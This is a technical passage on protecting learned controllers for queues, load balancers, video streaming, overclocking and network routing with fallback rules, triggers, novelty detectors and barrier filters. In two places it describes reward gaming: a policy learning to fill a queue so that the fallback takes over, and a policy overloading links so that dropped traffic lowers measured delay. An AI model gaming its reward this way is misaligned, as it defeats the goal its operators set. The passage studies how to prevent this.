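Some fallbacks, such as MaxWeight, need accurate service rates. If a server slows down and nobody updates its rate, MaxWeight may serve the wrong queue. Serving the longest queue requires only the queue lengths. To calculate a numerical bound, operators would also have to measure e during long backlogs, which are rare.

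Real arrivals are not independent from one step to the next, although Wigmore and colleagues assume they are. The simple derivation allows some dependence because it needs only an average surplus of e at each step, whatever happened before. A daily traffic cycle meets this condition if the fallback still has spare capacity at the peak, but a burst that exceeds capacity for many steps breaks it. If there is still enough spare capacity over every window of K steps, the derivation can use windows instead of single steps, but the term B/e can grow by a factor of K. With windows of 1,000 steps, the excess of 20 jobs in the example could become 20,000.

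A more serious problem arises when the backlog changes the arrivals or the service. Retries do this, as did garbage collection in the Twitter incident. Either can make e negative when the backlog is long, even if e is positive when it is short. The proof requires e to be positive at every length above U, so the fallback has to stop this feedback as well as schedule the remaining jobs sensibly.

When jobs need several resources, how much work a cluster can finish depends on how well the scheduler combines jobs to avoid stranding resources. A simple fallback may therefore be unstable at loads that a better scheduler could handle. A bound on the total backlog can also hide unfair treatment. If the fallback takes over only when the backlog reaches 100 jobs, a learned policy can leave one customer's 90 jobs waiting forever without triggering it, as long as the other queues hold fewer than 10 jobs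 in total.

Delayed measurements have a modest effect on the switch to the fallback. If the queue can change by at most 2 jobs per step and the readings are 50 steps old, the queue may grow by another 100 jobs before the fallback starts, which raises the tighter bound from 120 to 220. Delay can do much more harm to the fallback's own decisions. The threshold autoscaler in the earlier comparison swung wildly when its readings were 10 seconds old, so a rule that is stable with fresh readings may have no spare capacity with old ones. The operator has to establish that e is positive under the system's actual delay.

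A sudden surge first breaks the assumption of spare capacity. If traffic moves from one level to another and the fallback can handle both, the learned policy may no longer be the best one, but the queue remains stable. As soon as arrivals exceed what the fallback can serve, the bound no longer holds. If 12 jobs arrive per step for 1,000 steps and the servers can finish 10, the surge leaves 2,000 extra jobs. If arrivals then return to 9.9 per step, clearing those jobs takes about 20,000 steps, assuming no retries and no slowdown. A fallback that can refuse work keeps the spare capacity e positive during the surge as well, but it turns some requests away.

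## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback controller

A fallback controller with spare capacity can keep a queue bounded whatever the learned policy does, but only if it takes over in time. Run-time protection therefore needs a fallback controller, a trigger for switching to it, and a hand-back rule for when the policy may resume control.

Some fallback triggers monitor the state of the system. One based on queue length, for example, reacts only once a backlog has formed. Other triggers check for signs that conditions differ from those in training. These might react earlier, but unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, so they can also switch away from a policy that is working well.

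### A load balancer that learns under protection

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) adds this kind of protection to a load balancer that keeps learning while it runs. The load balancer distributes requests among ten simulated servers, with the same range of speeds as Park's. For each request, the policy picks a server and one of seven hedging timeouts, which set how long to wait before sending a duplicate request. The system doesn't cancel the slower copy when the faster one finishes.

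The trigger fires when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. The fallback then sends each request to the shortest queue, never hedges, and keeps control until every queue is empty. Meanwhile the policy incurs an extra penalty:

penalty per step = elapsed time × (unfinished requests + 500 × F)

where F is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. Each second under the fallback therefore costs the policy as much as 500 additional waiting requests. The penalty is necessary because the fallback does better than an untrained policy. Without the penalty, the policy would learn to fill a queue quickly so that the fallback took over.

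Mao and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind does not change the best policy, provided that the best policy never enters a forbidden state. Their simulation never meets this condition exactly, because requests arrive at random and a rare burst could push a queue past 100 under any policy. The penalty's effect on the best policy is probably small if the threshold is far above the usual queue length.

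The trigger also helps the policy to adapt. If the fallback takes over after being idle for 500,000 decisions, the training algorithm treats this as a sign of a changed workload and makes the policy's choices more random. The extra randomness fades over the next 10,000 to 100,000 decisions, depending on how often the fallback had to act.

The researchers changed the conditions three times without warning, first increasing the share of small requests, then doubling the request rate, and finally shuffling the servers' speeds. Each time, the policy soon drove a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. No queue reached 300, and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. The policy's inputs do not include the servers' speeds, so it could not observe the third change directly. The trigger still worked because sending requests to a slow server lengthens its queue.

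After adapting, the policy's response times were 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule's under the first workload and 11.5% lower under the third. However, the fixed rules with hedging used only the shortest and longest timeouts, 5 and 50 milliseconds, and a rule with a timeout between them might have narrowed the gap.

An unprotected agent's queues grew without bound in the first 1% of the run, while the agent was still learning from scratch. This is good evidence that such an agent needs protection, but the comparison does not test whether a trained policy would also have collapsed after the later workload changes. A protected policy can also perform worse than the fallback, contrary to Mao and colleagues' claim, because it can build up a queue of 100 requests before the fallback acts, and the fallback then has to clear it.

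### Retraining when the workload changes

Hamadanian and colleagues used a similar safeguard for the hedging policy whose queues had sometimes grown out of control during training. The safeguard switches hedging off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the policy when every queue has fewer than 3. Without it, latency during exploration could reach ten times the worst latency seen with it.

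The safeguard keeps the servers running, but the policy still has to learn each new workload. Learning one took about 728,000 decisions, or about four days at one decision every half second, and the policy spent much of that time trying bad actions.

Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on one workload for a long time gets worse at earlier ones. If an earlier workload returns, the policy has to spend days learning it again. Hamadanian and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate policy for each workload. A detector identifies the current workload from the arrival rate and job sizes, selects the matching policy, and starts a period of exploration only when the workload is new.

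On a production trace in which traffic changed slowly, this arrangement had 22% better tail latency on average than a single policy that kept learning. But when workloads alternated about every six minutes, a single policy that observed the arrival rate and job sizes did just as well, because it encountered all the workloads while learning.

The choice of detector mattered more than its accuracy. The simple detector could misidentify the workload 10% of the time without harming performance. A general-purpose method, which learns to predict the system's next state and flags a new workload when its predictions fail, did badly on the production traces. With its default settings, it created hundreds of separate policies, because real traffic fluctuates too much for failed predictions to reliably indicate a new workload.

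A fallback can also keep a policy from learning to handle the conditions that trigger it. If the fallback takes over whenever a video player's buffer runs low, the policy never learns what to do with a low buffer. In video experiments, Hamadanian and colleagues let the policy act only when the buffer was above a threshold, but gave it a false buffer reading, drawn at random between zero and the true level. The policy could then practise low-buffer decisions while the viewer still had plenty of video in reserve. They gradually lowered the threshold to zero, and the final policy performed as well as one trained without protection. This method works because a video buffer follows simple arithmetic, whereas the effects of a long backlog on real servers are harder to simulate.

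### Measuring how unfamiliar the conditions are

A low video buffer gives little warning, because the picture may freeze a few seconds later. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) therefore compares three signals for detecting when Pensieve is outside its training conditions, so that the system can switch to the simple buffer-based rule.

Their novelty signal uses only network speed. After each download, it calculates the average and spread of the last ten speeds. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, then checks whether the five latest pairs of average and spread fall inside that boundary. On artificial traces, which fluctuated more, it checked thirty pairs. The system switches to the fallback controller after three consecutive results outside the boundary.

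Another signal measures disagreement among five copies of Pensieve, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each decision, it discards the two copies furthest from the average and calculates

U = Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄)

where pᵢ is the set of probabilities that copy i gives to the available video qualities, p̄ is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the copies have learned the same behaviour, U is close to zero. The remaining signal works in much the same way, but uses five networks that estimate the future reward of a single policy. With either kind of disagreement, the player switches when the signal fluctuates too much over five decisions, several times in a row.

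Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recorded mobile connections, from Norway and Belgium, and four sets of artificial ones. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, for 6 matched and 30 mismatched combinations. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the thresholds until all three signals gave the same performance in the matched tests.

In those matched tests, unprotected Pensieve did best, followed by the protected versions and then the buffer rule. Protection therefore reduced the benefit of learning even when conditions had not changed. In the mismatched tests, unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Protection based on any of the three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Novelty gave the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement about future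 reward gave the highest single result.

Disagreement among the copies of Pensieve was much less useful, and on average it did worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that each copy learned a different good policy, so the copies disagreed even in familiar conditions. The disagreement threshold then had to be so high that it missed real mismatches. This suggests that choosing a policy by its agreement with other copies, which worked for Aurora, would be less reliable for Pensieve.

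The novelty detector was also the fastest to train. It took under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve and about four hours for each reward estimator.

Detection could be too slow in live use. Five pairs of readings cover 14 downloads, or 56 seconds of video, so a sudden change takes time to affect most of them. In the experiments, the network differed from the training data for the whole session, which made late detection less harmful. Rotman and colleagues also give no rule for returning control to Pensieve.

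In a system that needs a bounded backlog, a trigger that switches to the fallback when inputs look unfamiliar cannot replace one that switches when the queue is long. The proof that a queue threshold bounds the backlog requires the fallback to act whenever the queue is long, but an unfamiliarity trigger may leave the policy in control of a long queue if the policy's inputs look familiar. It also cannot detect a slow server until those inputs change. An operator can use both triggers and rely on the queue threshold for the bound.

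### Whether detection comes in time

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether an unfamiliarity detector raises the alarm early enough to prevent an accident, whereas the usual tests measure how well a detector separates changed conditions from ordinary ones. They used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The learned policy succeeded in 99 of 100 runs in its training conditions. They then ran it 100 times under each of five changes, such as making the box twenty times as heavy. An accident meant dropping the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

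One of their three detectors compared the current state with states from training. The other two, including one the group had developed earlier, predicted what would happen next and raised an alarm when the prediction was wrong. All three looked good and almost equal on a standard measure. Given one reading from ordinary conditions and one from changed conditions, each rated the changed one as more unusual about 90% of the time.

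To find out which accidents were preventable, the researchers replayed each run and stopped the arm earlier and earlier until the accident no longer happened. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment when stopping the arm would still have prevented the accident.

| Change | Runs with an accident | Accidents that stopping could prevent | Accidents detected in time | False alarms in runs without an accident |
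|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 83–98% | 98–100% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 10–43% | 40–56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58–81% | 97–98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 67–92% | 52–86% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18–32% | 100% |

The ranges span the results of the three detectors. The detector with the most timely alarms caught about 122 of the 198 accidents, according to the published rates. It also raised the alarm in about 227 of the 302 runs that would have ended without an accident. These count as false alarms because the policy did not need help, although the conditions had changed.

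Detection can be late because some changes affect the policy's inputs only after it acts. In the heavier box example, the inputs describe the position and movement of the arm and the box, so nothing looks unusual until the arm starts to lift the box. Similarly, a load balancer can detect a slow server only after sending it work.

The harm from switching late depends on whether the system can still recover under the fallback. In the earlier hedging example, suppose the proxy stops hedging once 100 copies are waiting. With current readings, it stops 1.125 seconds into the traffic spike, and the servers clear the backlog in a third of a second. If its readings are ten seconds old, about 2,275 copies are waiting when it stops. The servers then need almost six seconds to clear them, which users notice, but the system still recovers.

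Suppose that long queues fill the servers' memory, as they did at Twitter, and cut capacity from 1,000 copies a second to 500 once more than 2,000 are waiting. The prompt takeover still works, but the late one fails because 600 requests arrive each second even without hedging. In their proof, Mao and colleagues call such states *doomed*, meaning that no choice of actions can reliably keep the system out of the forbidden region. A trigger has to fire before the system enters a doomed state, so its threshold depends on what the fallback can handle as well as what the policy can.

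### Checking the data, the model and the result

A trigger can also measure the policy's mistakes directly. Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) describe *SOL*, a framework for learned controllers that run on the servers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure's servers run 77 kinds of management program alongside customers' work, and the researchers estimate that 35% of these could benefit from learning. SOL requires developers to write several separate safeguards for each learned controller.

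One such controller decides every second whether to run a processor above its normal speed. This overclocking uses more power and helps only some workloads. The controller discards physically impossible readings, such as more instructions per second than the processor can execute. It also compares the reward from overclocking over the last ten seconds with the reward that normal speed would have produced. If overclocking falls too far short, SOL blocks the policy's choices and uses normal speed.

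Another safeguard covers delays. Customers' work has priority, so the learning program may not get any processor time for a while. Each of its predictions therefore has an expiry time, and a separate, much simpler program carries out the actions. If this program receives no valid prediction for five seconds, it restores normal speed. The last safeguard does not depend on the policy. It measures how much useful work the processor is doing and restores normal speed if there is too little to justify overclocking.

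In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a failure increased power use by 268% without the safeguards and by 18% with them. Under normal operation, the controller improved performance by up to 41% and used less than half the power of constant overclocking. The tests used prototypes, so they do not show how the safeguards perform over years of production use.

SOL also has a sensible way of returning control to the learned policy. While the policy's choices are blocked, it continues to learn, and the controller still tries a random speed 10% of the time. If the controller always used normal speed instead, it would have no new data to show when overclocking had become useful again.

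The last safeguard is slower to engage than to release. It engages when the 90th percentile of useful work over the past 100 seconds is low, so it takes about 90 seconds to respond to a sudden drop in activity. It releases after slightly more than 10 seconds of high readings. This is reasonable for overclocking, where engaging late wastes a minute of power. A queue needs a safeguard that engages quickly and releases cautiously.

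A second SOL controller decides which data to keep in fast memory, based on how often programs use it. To save work, it checks most of the memory only occasionally, but it checks a random 10% as often as possible. If this sample shows that the controller is missing more than 25% of accesses, SOL stops using its predictions. Mao and colleagues suggest a similar check for video, in which a company could run the learned policy and a simple rule side by side for viewers on the same network. Such comparisons can reveal poor decisions even when conditions look familiar, but they need enough traffic to do so quickly.

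### Correcting an action without taking over

Some safeguards leave the policy in control and change only its unsafe actions. REGUARD's rules do this with corrections learned from past failures. A control barrier function does it with a formula for how close the system is to a limit. For a queue that should stay below 100 jobs, the distance to the limit is h = 100 − Q, and a typical condition is

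h(next step) ≥ 0.9 × h(now)

With 50 jobs waiting, the queue may grow by at most five in the next step, and with 90 waiting, by at most one. The safeguard rejects actions that would break this condition, so it restricts the policy more as the queue approaches the limit. To do this, the safeguard must predict the effect of each action.

*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024) applies the idea to a company network. The learned policy splits the traffic between each pair of offices over two paths, an internet connection and a private line. If the policy proposes a split that would overload a link, the system searches for the closest split that would not.

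For example, suppose 120 megabits per second of traffic have to cross two links with capacities of 100 and 50. An even split would put 60 on the smaller link. The closest safe split puts 50 on the smaller link, about 42% of the traffic, and 70 on the larger one.

The filter also operates during training, so the policy never needs to overload a real link to learn. It also keeps the policy from earning rewards by causing traffic to be dropped. An overloaded link drops some of its traffic, which then no longer counts toward the average delay, so a policy rewarded only for low delay can benefit from overloading it. In their simulations, Dinh and colleagues report delays close to the best possible and full compliance with the capacity limits.

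They describe the guarantee as hard, but it depends on several conditions. The filter searches a limited number of random alternatives near the proposed split, and it may not find a safe one even if one exists. Demand can also rise between updates. In the example, 10% more traffic would overload the smaller link by putting 55 megabits per second on it. If total demand exceeds 150 megabits per second, no safe split exists. A link at 100% of its capacity also has no room for random bursts, so the operator should set the limit lower.

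### False alarms that erase the gain

Every unnecessary takeover replaces the learned policy with a controller that is usually worse. Suppose the policy saves a share s compared with the existing rule, and the fallback costs a share c more than that rule. If the policy stays in control for an average time u and each takeover lasts for an average time d, the net saving is

(s × u − c × d) / (u + d)

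If a policy makes a decision every half second and its detector wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of ordinary decisions, the policy runs for an average of 50 seconds before a false alarm. Haider and colleagues set their thresholds at this 1% rate, which is common in machine learning. If the policy saves 3% compared with the existing rule, and each alarm hands control back to that rule for 50 seconds, the saving falls to 1.5%. With ten-minute takeovers, it falls to 0.23%. If takeovers last 50 seconds but the fallback costs 5% more than the existing rule, the whole system costs 1% more than the existing rule alone.

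The last case is realistic because a safe fallback often performs poorly in everyday use. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the fallback never hedged requests, so its 90th-percentile response times were poor under both workloads they compared.

Requiring three alarms in a row considerably reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million decisions, or once every six days. But consecutive readings overlap and resemble each other, so the actual rate would be higher. The rule also delays every genuine alarm by two decisions.

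An operator can limit false alarms more reliably by setting the threshold from whole periods of ordinary operation. Suppose the operator records the highest unfamiliarity score in each of 999 ordinary hours and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of these. If a new hour is interchangeable with the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%, which allows up to about 88 hours with false alarms a year on average.

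Such a guarantee covers only ordinary hours, so it does not limit how many dangerous hours the detector misses. It also stops holding if normal traffic gradually changes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes late and missed detections more common.

### Switching back and forth

If control returns as soon as the queue falls below the trigger, the two controllers can alternate every few steps. The systems above handle this in different ways:

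| System | Takeover | Return of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues' load balancer | One queue reaches 100 requests | All queues are empty |
| Hamadanian and colleagues' hedging policy | One queue passes 50 jobs | All queues are below 3 jobs |
| Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector | Three unfamiliar results in a row | No rule given |
| Wang and colleagues' overclocking controller | A safeguard detects a problem | The safeguard's condition clears |

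A wide gap between the takeover and return thresholds makes switching less frequent, but it does not give the learned policy a larger share of the time. Suppose a queue grows by 2 jobs per step under the policy and shrinks by 0.5 under the fallback. If the fallback takes over at 100 jobs and returns control at zero, the policy runs for 50 steps and the fallback for 200. If the fallback returns control at 99 instead, control switches every two or three steps on average, but the fallback still runs 80% of the time. The wide gap does shorten the average queue, to about 50 jobs instead of about 100.

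A frozen policy that cannot handle the current workload would repeat this cycle until the workload changed. The safeguard would prevent a collapse, but the fallback would run most of the time, and backlogs would build up regularly while the policy was in control. Retraining can end the cycle, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiment. An operator who does not want to train on live traffic could instead count the takeovers and leave the fallback in control once they become too frequent.

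### A fallback that cannot recover

The fallback has to start from whatever state the policy has created. Mao and colleagues' fallback can drain the queues only if the servers have spare capacity. In Haider and colleagues' tests, stopping the arm, no matter when, would not have prevented 47 of the 198 accidents. Of those 47, 41 involved the moving box, which keeps moving after the arm stops. Even a perfect detector could have prevented only 40% of the accidents in the moving-box tests.

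A fallback may also work well for one controller but fail when many need it at once. Waymo's driverless taxis can ask a person for confirmation when they are in an unfamiliar situation. A power cut across San Francisco in December 2025 put many of them in the same situation at the same time, and the company says their requests piled up.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the waits can grow. Suppose 50 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving for two minutes between requests, would send 250 a minute if no car had to wait. Since the staff can answer only 100, each car gets an answer once every five minutes on average, spending two of those minutes driving and three waiting.

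Such a fallback has its own queue, and the operator needs to check that the queue stays stable when most of the controllers switch to the fallback at once. Testing one controller at a time would not reveal an overload. SOL's overclocking controller avoids this problem because each server can return to normal speed without help from a person or another machine.
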